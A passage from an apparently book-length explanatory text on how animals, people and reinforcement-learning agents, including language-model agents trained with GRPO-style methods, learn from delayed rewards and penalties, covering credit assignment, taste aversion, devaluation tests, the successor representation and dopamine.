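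Rats appear to discount penalties in this way. In *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, rats chose between a safe lever and one that brought a large reward and a shock. The longer the shock was delayed, the more often they chose the punished lever. They also moved less while waiting after pressing the punished lever than after pressing the safe one (p = 0.001). They seem to have expected the shock, so discounting explains their choices better than ignorance of the shock does.

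Delay also makes learning itself harder. According to *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, normal rats can learn to respond for a reward that comes up to 32 seconds later, or 64 seconds if they already know the chamber. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, learned normally when the reward was immediate but poorly when it was delayed. Damage after training also impaired responding, and the impairment was greater at longer delays, so the same region may be involved in both problems.

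People often seem not to know which of their actions causes a penalty. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2021) attributed people's insensitivity to punishment to this failure. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* then pooled three experiments in which 404 people clicked for points using two actions, one of which also led to losses. From experience alone, 104 people learned to avoid the punished action. Another 191 kept using both until the experimenters told them which one caused the losses. The remaining 109 didn't switch even then.

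Habit doesn't seem to explain that last group's behavior. *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment* found that people who failed to avoid punishment could accurately report how they had divided their clicks, and said that this division was the best way to earn points. They also valued the outcomes no differently from other people. These experiments are about blaming the wrong action, or nothing at all, rather than about delay itself, but they suggest that even a correct explanation of the cause doesn't always change the choice.

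### Moving the penalty back to its cause

When an agent fails to learn from a late penalty, one remedy is to change when the penalty counts. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) proposes this after proving that the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the number of delay steps. Monte Carlo avoids that bias, but the number of states that a delayed reward affects can also grow exponentially.

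Whether learning time grows exponentially with the length of the chain depends on the learning rate. With α fixed at 0.1, state 1 gets halfway to its correct value after 47 episodes on the five-state chain and about 97 on a ten-state chain, so the growth is roughly linear. If the learner instead uses a rate of 1/n on the nth visit to a state, which makes each value a plain average of its past targets, getting halfway takes 57 episodes with five states and nearly 9,000 with ten. The usual convergence proofs require a shrinking learning rate, so a learner that is guaranteed to reach the correct values eventually can take a very long time to do so.

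RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards) trains a second network to predict the total return of an episode from what has happened so far. It then gives each step a new reward equal to the change in that prediction.

Suppose state 1 now offers a choice between a bad route that ends in −1 and a good route that ends in 0, and the agent has been taking each half the time. Before the choice, a well-trained predictor gives −0.5. Once the agent takes the bad route, the prediction drops to −1 and stays there until the end. The choice therefore receives a reward of −0.5, or +0.5 for the good route, and the later steps receive 0. The penalty has moved to the step that caused it, and the agent can learn the value of each route by averaging an immediate reward. A correction at the end of the episode makes up for any prediction error, so the total return stays the same and the best policy doesn't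 change.

The method shifts much of the difficulty to the predictor, which has to learn from complete episodes which events matter. This is ordinary supervised learning, which neural networks do well. The predictor is a network with memory, so it can store a key event when it happens and otherwise leave its prediction unchanged.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a grid with a time bomb. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away brings a small reward, but an agent that visits the bomb has an even chance of receiving a reward of 1,000 at the end. The immediate rewards therefore favour the wrong choice, which is to run away. RUDDER learned the task significantly faster than Monte Carlo and Q-learning with traces at λ = 0.9, and its lead over Q-learning grew exponentially with the delay. The discount factor was 1 throughout, so discounting of late rewards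 doesn't explain why the other methods were slower.

The results on Atari video games were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, and compared it with PPO alone on 52 games. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games and PPO alone in 23. The gains were large in four games chosen for their long delays. In *Bowling*, for example, where about 200 frames separate the throw from the reward, the average score rose from 56 to 192. RUDDER's predictor takes extra time to train, works poorly on extremely long sequences, and may reward steps that had nothing to do with the outcome.

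### Blame in language model agents

Developers now train language models as agents for tasks that take extremely long sequences of actions, such as fixing software or shopping on a website, and the only reward often comes at the end, based on success or failure. Zhang reports that such episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-repair setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

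GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular training method, stores no values. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. GRPO applies that score to every token in the attempt, so, as Zhang points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang roughly estimates that with 100 turns and a single pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is about 100 times noisier than in a single-turn task.

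Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, of which 56 introduce a new way to assign credit. Some of these methods build directly on RUDDER and spread the final reward over steps or tokens. Others go back to an intermediate point, let the model continue from there several times, and average the results. This gives a value estimate without a learned value network, but the extra continuations take computing time.

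Another approach needs less computation because it relies on attempts at the same task often passing through the same state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which collects all the actions the model took from one state and compares what followed. In the paper's example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, one attempt opens the second item on a results page, finds it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. Another attempt clicks through to the next page and fails. All three choices started from the same results page. GiGPO ranks the first item highest, the second item lower because success came later, and the next page lowest. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that take up to 50 steps, and by more than 9%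 on WebShop. It added less than 0.002% to the training time.

But GiGPO still scores each action by how the attempt containing it ended. If the attempt failed, every action in it has a return of 0. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In one failed attempt, the agent opens the cabinet, which is useful, and then wanders off to a countertop. In another, it "goes to" the cabinet when it is already there. GiGPO can assign about the same blame to opening the cabinet as to the pointless move.

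PGPO gives each state a value, which is the average return over all visits to it in the group of attempts. An action's score is the value of the state it leads to minus the value of the state it was taken in. Suppose the agent reaches the closed cabinet four times and succeeds after one of those visits, which gives that state a value of 0.25. It reaches the open cabinet twice and succeeds after one of those visits, for a value of 0.5. Opening the cabinet therefore scores +0.25, even in an attempt that later fails. This score is a TD error computed from averages over a few attempts.

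This brings back bootstrapping, along with its weaknesses. If no attempt succeeds, every average is 0 and PGPO can't distinguish good actions from bad ones, although that is when the agent most needs help. Zheng and colleagues also treat two states as the same if the agent's current observation is word for word the same. An agent at the cabinet with a cold mug may see the same text as one with a hot mug. The attempt with the cold mug will fail, but because the two states look identical, the method can't trace the failure back to the forgotten heating.

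Comparisons at a single state are also noisy, because what happens afterwards may have little to do with the action. In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this local credit less weight when more of the variation in returns comes from later randomness rather than the action. They report consistent improvements with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the score for the whole attempt with the score for the single step, in proportions set by the model's uncertainty about each response. Its average success rate on ALFWorld and WebShop was higher than that of the methods it was compared with. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-evaluates earlier steps once the outcome is known.

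Logs alone also cannot always show which action is better, however they are analyzed. Zhang describes an agent whose action always happens to match a hidden coin toss, and which always succeeds. In one world, the first action always works and the second works only on tails. In another, the second always works and the first works only on heads. If the agent takes the first action on heads and the second on tails, both worlds produce the same records, although the first action is better on average in one and worse in the other. Telling the worlds apart requires restoring the environment to the moment before the choice and trying the other action, which is easy in a simulated kitchen but often impossible on a live website. *Depth Before Breadth* (November 2026) still described assigning credit to intermediate decisions as difficult when the only feedback comes at the end.

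### How mice connect a flavour with a later illness

After a single illness, animals can learn to avoid a food they ate hours earlier, something none of these methods does easily. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion, and it can fade if the animal later encounters the same taste without becoming ill, according to the review *Taste Processing*.

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied how the brain links a flavour to illness that comes later. Mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which some had never tasted and others had drunk on four earlier days. Thirty minutes later, the researchers injected them with lithium chloride to make them feel ill. Two days after that, each mouse could choose between the drink and water. The mice that were new to the flavour strongly avoided it, while those that already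 knew it still preferred it to water.

This differs from an ordinary eligibility trace, which would assign equal blame to a new flavour and a familiar one after the same delay. The mouse seems to start by assuming that illness comes from something it ate recently and hadn't eaten before. That assumption greatly reduces the number of possible causes, but it will mislead an animal when a familiar food has gone bad.

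Zimmerman and colleagues considered three ways the brain could link the flavour with the illness. Neurons that respond to the flavour might stay active until the illness comes. The illness might switch those same neurons back on, or it might activate different neurons that join the memory later. To find out, they recorded individual neurons in the central amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats, while the mice drank, fell ill and later tasted the flavour again. They moved the mice to a different place after the drink so that the surroundings wouldn't remind them of it.

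The new flavour activated 34% of the recorded neurons, compared with 17% for a familiar flavour and 11% for water. Almost all of these neurons became less active once drinking stopped, which rules out the first explanation. When the researchers then stimulated a group of hindbrain neurons that signal sickness, the neurons that had responded to the new flavour became active again, while those that had responded to water mostly didn't. Real illness from lithium chloride had the same effect. Two days later, the flavour neurons that had reacted most strongly to the sickness signal also responded more strongly to the flavour.

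Several interventions suggest that this pathway helps cause the learning. Stimulating the sickness neurons half an hour after the drink, without lithium chloride, created an aversion to a new flavour but not to a familiar one. When the researchers destroyed these neurons, illness no longer selectively reactivated the flavour neurons, and the mice learned less well. Blocking only their connection to the central amygdala weakened learning but did not abolish it, so other routes must contribute.

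New flavours, but not familiar ones, raised the activity of an enzyme called protein kinase A in the central amygdala. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that this could act as a "biochemical eligibility trace" by making the flavour neurons easier to reactivate when the signal comes much later. The measured rise lasted only tens of seconds, so the idea depends on slower effects further along the pathway, which they didn't measure. They also don't know how well the mechanism would separate two new flavours from the same meal.

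### Learning backwards from outcomes

In the mouse experiment, the illness brought back the neural activity evoked by a flavour half an hour earlier, so the learning didn't need to move back through the states in between. This resembles ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), a rival theory of dopamine, although Zimmerman and colleagues didn't test it.

TD learning is prospective, meaning that it learns what tends to follow each cue. In ANCCR, animals learn retrospectively, by checking what came before an important event. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes a calculation in which the learner keeps two averages of each cue's eligibility trace, one taken only when rewards arrive and one taken all the time. If the first is higher, the cue tends to precede rewards and may be a cause of them.

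The two directions can give very different answers. Suppose an animal hears 100 tones and gets 10 rewards, each of them after a tone. Looking forwards, a tone leads to reward only 10% of the time. Looking backwards, every reward had a tone before it. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, explain that an animal can get from the second number to the first with Bayes' rule:

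P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

In the example, this is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. The agent only needs to store the backward association and how common cues and rewards are.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to tell the two theories apart. Mice learned that odour A brought water 75% of the time. Then one group also got water at other times without warning, while a second group got the same extra water after a new odour, C. Odour A still brought water 75% of the time in both groups. The first group licked less in anticipation when they smelled A, and their dopamine response to it fell. In the second group, licking didn't change and the dopamine response fell much less.

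ANCCR predicts a similar drop in both groups because the same share of rewards now comes without A in each. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none reproduced the results. TD can explain the results through the value of the waiting period between trials. The dopamine response to A reflects the jump in value when A appears. If water can arrive without warning, the waiting period becomes more valuable and the jump becomes smaller. When odour C announces the extra water, an odour always comes before the water, so the waiting period gains less value.

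TD passes this test only if the waiting period is described in the right way. A version with no states between trials predicts no drop in either group, and one with a perfect internal clock predicts a drop in both. The version that worked best had an early and a late waiting state, with the mouse unsure which one it was in. Qian and colleagues also trained small recurrent neural networks on the same odours and rewards, using only TD errors, and the networks developed similar states without anyone building them in. This weakens the reasonable objection that the researchers chose their description to fit the data.

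Defending ANCCR, Jeong and colleagues reply that the mice may have treated odours A and C as partly the same, since both came before water. Water after C would then partly count as water after A, so the link between A and water would weaken more slowly. The mice learned about C quickly, which fits this explanation. However, such generalisation is an addition to the original theory, and Jeong and colleagues agree that neither theory includes it by itself.

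Their new experiments are harder to explain with TD. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. For one group, A was then played repeatedly without sugar until the mice stopped licking in response. When sugar followed A again, they resumed licking within a few trials, so they hadn't forgotten the association. A second group had the same unrewarded A trials mixed with B trials that still brought sugar. These mice relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. According to ANCCR, an animal updates the backward association only when a reward arrives. The first group got no rewards during the unrewarded phase, so the association didn't change. The second group kept getting rewards that A hadn't preceded, which weakened the association.

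Jeong and colleagues found that a third group of mice relearned A slowly even though they had five days of A without sugar before any days with B and sugar. They tested this group because the prediction-error account could still hold if mice learned a separate set of values for each situation they thought they were in, and switched back to the old set when rewards returned. In that case, the old memory of A should already have been safe when the B trials began. When shocks replaced sugar, mice that also received them without warning during the period when the tone came alone took much longer to learn to fear the tone again.

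The time between outcomes also affects how many trials learning takes. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave mice a tone and sugar water either every minute or every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second only 8.8, so both needed about the same total time. When shocks were three times further apart, mice learned to freeze at the warning tone in about a third as many trials. A TD model can reproduce either group's result with a suitable learning rate, but the standard model doesn't explain why the rate should rise in proportion to the gap, whereas ANCCR predicts that it will. If the same rule holds for illness, which is rare, it would help explain why an animal can learn to avoid a food after one bad meal.

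Qian and colleagues' results count against ANCCR in its original form, and the relearning results count against TD in the form usually used to model the brain. In most of these experiments, the outcome followed its cue within seconds, so the dispute is largely about how animals learn over short delays. Nobody has yet tested the two theories against each other over the half-hour to several hours that separate a meal from an illness.

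## When an outcome loses its worth, do the cues for it lose theirs?

Psychologists use the devaluation test to find out whether an animal chooses from stored values or works out what its actions will lead to. They first train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, in a different place with no lever, they let the rat eat the same food and make the rat ill. They then return it to the lever and count how often it presses. The lever no longer delivers food, because even a model-free learner would start to lower the lever's value once a press brought it the food that had been paired with illness.

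Gershman, Markman and Otto describe Adams's classic 1982 result in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*. Rats that had learned to press a lever for sucrose pressed less after the sucrose had made them ill elsewhere, although pressing had never led to illness. Rats with much more training kept pressing. Later experiments found similar effects of overtraining in people.

Extra practice makes an animal respond less sensibly because the animal comes to rely on stored values, which cause errors if the outcome changes. Stored values need many trials to become accurate, whereas a rat that knows what the lever does can compute a decent answer early on, with some effort each time. After enough practice, the stored value is about as accurate and takes much less effort to use, so relying on it is a problem only when the outcome changes.

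According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017), rats stop adjusting to devaluation after damage to a circuit through the dorsomedial striatum. After damage to the neighbouring circuit through the dorsolateral striatum, they keep adjusting even when overtrained. This suggests that one system plans and a separate one stores values. But the two circuits have a similar layout and similar dopamine input, which is puzzling if only the value-storing one learns from TD errors. Russek and colleagues explore a type of learner that could explain this, because it uses TD errors and still adjusts to devaluation.

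### Three learners and one spoiled pellet

The rat in the earlier example learned in its home cage, away from the tone, that pellets are now worth −1. With γ = 0.9, a model-free learner still values the tone at the stored 0.9, while a model-based learner computes a value of −0.9.

The third learner uses the successor representation. For each state, it stores how often it expects to visit every other state from there, with later visits counting for less. M(s, s′) is this discounted number of visits to s′ after starting from s, including the present moment if the two states are the same. The learner separately stores R(s′), the immediate reward in each state, and multiplies the two when it needs a value:

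V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), or V = MR for short

The tone's row of M contains 1 for the tone and 0.9 for the pellet. Before the illness, the tone's value is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The illness changes only the pellet's entry in R, from 1 to −1, so the tone's value becomes 1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. The learner gets the same value as the planner without simulating any steps.

It can learn M with an ordinary TD rule in which visits take the place of rewards. For every state j, after a step from s to s′:

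M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α[1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

The term 1(s = j) is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. If the tone's entry for the pellet starts at 0, the first step from tone to pellet produces an error of 0.9, and with α = 0.1 the entry rises to 0.09. So the same kind of error signal could train both a habit system and one that adjusts to devaluation.

The successor representation also reduces computation. A planner that looks ten steps ahead, with two choices at each step, has 1,024 paths to consider. The successor representation needs only one row of stored numbers and a list of rewards. To choose between actions, the learner needs a row for each action.

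### When the route changes instead

Using M saves computation, but each row summarises a whole sequence of steps, so the learner can't replace one step in the middle.

Suppose the rat now passes through an extra state. It hears the tone, goes to the tray and finds a pellet worth +1, so the tone's value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The experimenter then puts the rat straight at the tray, without playing the tone, and the tray holds a bitter tablet worth −1. The experimenter repeats this until the rat has thoroughly learned that the tray now leads to the tablet.

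A model-based learner replaces one link in its model and computes a value of −0.81 for the tone. The successor learner corrects the tray's row of M, but the tone has its own row, which still contains 0.81 for the pellet and 0 for the tablet:

V(tone) = 0.81 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 0.81

So the rat goes to the tray. The tone's row changes only when the rat goes from the tone to the tray again. With α = 0.1, the tone's value turns negative on the seventh trip, as it does for the model-free learner. The table gives the tone's value just before the next tone sounds, with the tray included in every case.

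| | Before | Pellet turns bad | Tray leads to the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Successor representation | 0.81 | −0.81 | 0.81 |
| Model-based | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

Most evidence for planning in animals and people comes from tests like the one in the middle column, where full planning and the successor representation give the same answer. To tell them apart, an experiment has to change the route. In old experiments of this kind, a barrier blocks a rat's usual corridor through a maze, and the rat has to find the best way round. Animals sometimes solve these problems immediately, so they can't be relying on the successor representation alone.

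One study compared both kinds of change directly in people. In its first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. In each game, they watched sequences of three pictures that ended in a reward and learned which starting picture led to more reward. Then they saw only the second and third pictures. In some games, the two final rewards had been swapped. In others, the rewards were the same, but each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending. Either change made the better starting picture the worse one. Afterwards, participants again rated their preference between the two starting pictures.

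People revised their preference after the rewards were swapped and after the route changed, but more after the rewards were swapped (p < 0.01). When neither had changed, their preference barely moved. They also took longer to answer after a change of route than after a change of reward. A pure planner should do equally well in both conditions, while a pure successor learner should fail completely when the route changes. A mixture of the two fitted the results best.

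In a second experiment, 88 people steered a character through the rooms of a castle. One condition tested whether people just learn about rewards more easily than about routes. A large new reward appeared in a room that had not been worth visiting, which changed the best choice at the middle stage and therefore at the start. Although the new information was about a reward, a successor representation should still fail, because its stored row for the first choice assumes the old behaviour at the middle stage. People did about as badly here as after a change of route (p = 0.58 for the difference), and worse than when they could work out the answer from an ordinary change of reward alone (p = 0.004). Easier learning about rewards is therefore unlikely to be the explanation.

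### Learning from replayed experience

A learner that stores values can also pass the devaluation test if it updates them from simulated experience between real experiences. Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, works this way. The agent chooses actions from stored values, like any model-free learner, but it also learns a model. To simulate an experience, it picks a state and action from memory, uses the model to predict what follows, and updates the stored value as if the prediction had really happened.

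For the rat in its home cage, the pellet's value is already −1. Each time the rat replays the step from tone to pellet, the tone's value moves a tenth of the way towards −0.9. It turns negative on the seventh replay, even though the tone has not sounded again. Replay can handle a change of route in the same way. If the rat has too little time for replay, it still goes to the tray, so a Dyna learner may fail a test immediately after the illness and pass it the next day.

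Gershman and colleagues designed four experiments to detect this process. People first learned that choosing A led to one screen and choosing B led to another. Then they chose only between A and B, for small rewards, and A gave larger rewards than B. Next they made only the later choices, and found that the screen reached from B offered much larger rewards. Finally, they chose only between A and B again.

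A simple model-free learner should still choose A at the end, because it never experienced the first choice and the later rewards together. A planner should also choose A, because the later screens are no longer part of the task and A gives the larger immediate reward. But a learner that replayed the routes in between has already added the later rewards to B's stored value and can't remove them, so it should move towards B.

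People moved towards B, but they moved less if they had to do a demanding second task while learning about the later rewards, as one would expect if replay competes for the same mental resources. However, the instructions had told participants to consider the later screens when making their first choice, so some may have kept following that advice at the end. In the fourth experiment, Gershman and colleagues gave people the second task during the final choices instead, to check whether the effect came from planning at that point. They concluded that replay was the more natural explanation, but noted that other versions of planning and model-free learning could probably reproduce the results.

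Replay could also correct the successor representation. Russek and colleagues propose one version that recomputes M at the moment of choice and another that updates M by replaying past experience. Either could explain why people in the picture and castle experiments partly adjusted to a new route. We can't tell from these experiments whether the participants planned at the moment of choice or had replayed the new route beforehand.

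### The devaluation test for artificial agents

The first widely used artificial agents with learned models did not pass these tests easily, though one might expect them to. In 2020, Harm van Seijen and colleagues introduced a test called LoCA (local change adaptation), modelled on the animal experiments. An agent first learns a task with two goals, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The better goal's reward then drops to 1, and for a while the agent moves only in a small area around that goal. It then starts from anywhere and should head for the goal worth 2.

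They tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that had learned to play Go and Atari games by planning with a learned model. It adapted far less well than a good planner would. Two years later, Yi Wan and colleagues reported similar failures in PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn to predict what will happen and use those predictions to choose actions or train a policy.

Part of the problem was that outdated steps in the training buffer kept the model predicting the old reward of 4. But emptying the buffer left the agent training only on steps from the small area around the goal, and its network began to lose what it had learned about everywhere else.

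In 2023, Ali Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues fixed this by deleting only the old steps from the same neighbourhood whenever a new step came in. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna could all adapt to the new reward. These agents are several years old, so we can't infer from their scores what newer systems can do. But their earlier failures show that having a model isn't enough, because an agent also has to correct the part of the model that has become wrong, keep the rest intact, and carry the correction back to states far from the change.

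### A lever for the saltiest water

In every test described so far, the learner experienced the outcome at its new worth before meeting the cue again. The rat had been ill, and the artificial agent had collected the smaller reward. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested the cue without first giving the learner that experience.

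Researchers trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid briefly out of the wall, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube released salt water into the rat's mouth, about three times as salty as the sea. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. The rats didn't have to press the levers. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

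The researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the body behave as if it were badly short of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared again, with nothing in the tube. The rats went straight to the salt lever the first time it came out, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third one, so the drugs hadn't just made them more excited about levers in general.

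The rats didn't taste the salt water again until later that day, and they now responded to it with the mouth and tongue movements that rats make to pleasant tastes. A few days afterwards, when their bodies had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted such strong salt water since the earlier test.

None of the three learners can do this as described. All three have learned from experience that salt water has a negative reward, say −1. The model-free learner has a stored value of −0.9 for the lever. The model-based learner and the successor learner calculate the same value, because they correctly predict that the lever leads to salt water and have only ever received a negative reward for it. To do what the rats did, a learner has to remember that the lever leads to a salty *taste* and work out the value of that taste from the current state of its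 body.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* builds this into the formula for a cue's value with a factor κ (kappa), which represents the state of the body and brain at that moment. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the cue's momentary value is:

r + log κ + γV(next state)

When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −1, κ rises to 10 and no later reward is expected, the value becomes −1 + 2.3 = +1.3. Adding the logarithm can therefore make a bad cue good, whereas multiplying the reward by κ could only make it more or less bad.

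The formula reproduces the reversal, but κ must apply only to salt, since the sugar lever didn't become more attractive. The brain evidently connects a lack of salt with a cue for salt, but the formula doesn't explain how. Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, had already argued that the brain can combine new bodily signals with what a cue predicts, and so make an animal want something it has never liked.

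### Sugar water for thirsty rats

Other rats have failed a test that looks very similar. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty and disconnected the lever and the chain. A thirsty rat should prefer the lever, but these rats pressed it no more often than they pulled the chain.

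Another group had earlier received sugar water and pellets while thirsty, with no lever or chain present. In the test, these rats strongly preferred the lever. Apparently, they had needed to learn that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Robinson and Berridge note that rats have also needed it with salt, and did not work for salt when newly short of it until they had tasted it in that state.

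One exception is that rats preferred the lever straight away when the sugar water was more dilute. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, and that the rats already had the necessary experience to generalise from because they had drunk water when thirsty all their lives.

When rats first become short of salt, they can also start pressing a lever for it more often at once, without tasting it again. A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague found a possible reason. Some rats pressed the lever for salt water and got plain water free, while others pressed for plain water and got salt water free. When the rats later became short of salt, both groups pressed equally often, even though one group's presses had only ever earned plain water. They pressed more because they were in a place where they had tasted salt and the lever was something to do there,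 not because they had worked out that pressing would bring salt.

Robinson and Berridge think the difference depends on what the rat has to evaluate. Their lever was a cue that led directly to a taste, and a bodily state can immediately change how attractive such a cue is. An action aimed at an outcome depends more on the rat's memory of how good the outcome was, and that memory needs updating.

Distance in time may matter just as much. In the salt experiment, the taste arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas in the sugar-water experiment the rat had to press the lever, walk to the drink, push open a flap and drink. Balleine measured lever pressing and flap opening separately in 1992. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry still pressed often when full, but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Without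 having tried the food in the new state, both groups adjusted how often they opened the flap to match their current hunger, but not how often they pressed the lever.

Dickinson noticed the same thing in himself. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt fine until he was close enough to see the fruit on the stalls. Then he began to feel sick, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. He had already learned to associate watermelon with vomiting, as the mice in the previous section learned to associate grape Kool-Aid with illness, but the thought of watermelon still appealed to him until he saw it.

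This fits a theory in which the brain makes two kinds of prediction. One is a general prediction of how well things will go, much like V in a TD learner. It can account for hunger or thirst, but only in ways learned from experience. The other kind consists of many narrow predictions, such as that salt is about to reach the mouth. These go to inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that respond according to what the body needs, so a rat doesn't need to learn that salt is good when it lacks salt. The narrow predictions seem to weaken quickly with delay or distraction, though, so they influence behavior at the flap and the watermelon stall but not at the lever or on the walk into town.

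The theory explains the results for both the salt rats and the thirsty rats, but it is so flexible that it would be hard to disprove. The two experiments differed in the substance as well as the delay, and rats may have an inborn response to salt that they lack for sugar water. The salt rats may also have learned something relevant earlier in life, since their ordinary food contained some salt and they could have been slightly short of it at times. If so, their general prediction may have generalised without any specialised brain circuitry.

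### One value for each need

A simpler design keeps several values for each cue. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals learn a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and then weight these values by what they currently need:

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + …

Here V₁ might be the water that the animal expects to follow the cue, V₂ the food, and the weights w₁ and w₂ its present thirst and hunger. Each value has its own TD error:

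δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

Suppose the salt lever has a salt value of 0.9. If salt has a weight of −1 in a normal rat, the lever is worth −0.9. If a salt shortage changes the weight to +1, the lever is worth +0.9 the next time it appears, with no change to any stored value, and a cue for sugar is unaffected. This method needs much less storage than a successor representation because it stores one number per state for each kind of reward, instead of one for every other state.

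It also has limits that the successor representation doesn't have. If one brand of pellet makes the rat ill, the rat shouldn't change its weight for food as a whole, because other foods are still good. It would need a separate value for each food it might have to avoid. This design also fails when the route changes, for the same reason the other stored values do.

The thirsty rats are a more direct problem. If they had learned a water value for the lever while hungry, thirst should have raised that value's weight and made them press immediately, but they didn't. Perhaps a hungry rat doesn't register the water in sugar water as a reward, so the lever never gains much of a water value. Or perhaps animals have to learn the weights too.

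Millidge and colleagues predict that individual dopamine neurons respond more to errors about some kinds of reward than others. Researchers can test this with recordings. If the prediction is right, the differences between dopamine neurons that look like exceptions to TD learning might partly reflect the animal's different needs.

### What dopamine does when the body changes

If dopamine carries an error signal, it should matter whether that signal reflects the body's needs. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues measured dopamine release while rats chose between food and sucrose solution after filling up on one of them. Dopamine release in response to the reward they had filled up on dropped quickly and selectively. After filling up on food, the rats also released more dopamine in response to sucrose.

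With salt, the drop can happen within a single session. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation of sodium appetite*, gave salt solution to rats that were short of salt. When the solution was strong, the rats' positive reactions and dopamine release both declined as they made up the shortage. Both changes were abrupt in the rats that reached satiation, and dopamine release fell just before the behaviour changed.

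These are responses to the outcome itself. Ten years earlier, the same laboratory had found that responses to cues were different. Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) recorded dopamine release in rats' nucleus accumbens while delivering strong salt water into their mouths. Rats that were short of salt responded with a burst of dopamine, even if they had never tasted such a solution before, while rats with enough salt did not. The dopamine response to the outcome therefore depended on the body's needs and required no experience.

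The researchers then trained rats to expect salt water after a cue. Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018), in *Parallels and Overlap*, a review from the same laboratory, sets out the results:

| State during training | State during the test | Dopamine response to the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Enough salt | Short of salt | Absent |
| Short of salt | Short of salt | Strong |
| Short of salt | Enough salt | Absent |

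The first row describes the situation of Robinson and Berridge's rats. They rushed to the lever at its first appearance, yet in Cone and colleagues' experiment a cue with the same history produced no dopamine response. The rats needed good experiences with salt before a cue for it produced one. After that, the cue produced the response only when the rats needed salt.

A TD learner can produce this pattern if the states it learns about include the condition of its body. Seeing the cue while short of salt and seeing it with enough salt are then two states with separate values. A rat trained in one has no positive value stored for the other, so the cue produces no dopamine burst when the rat's body changes. That would make these recordings good evidence for a stored value and explain why rats had to taste sugar water while thirsty.

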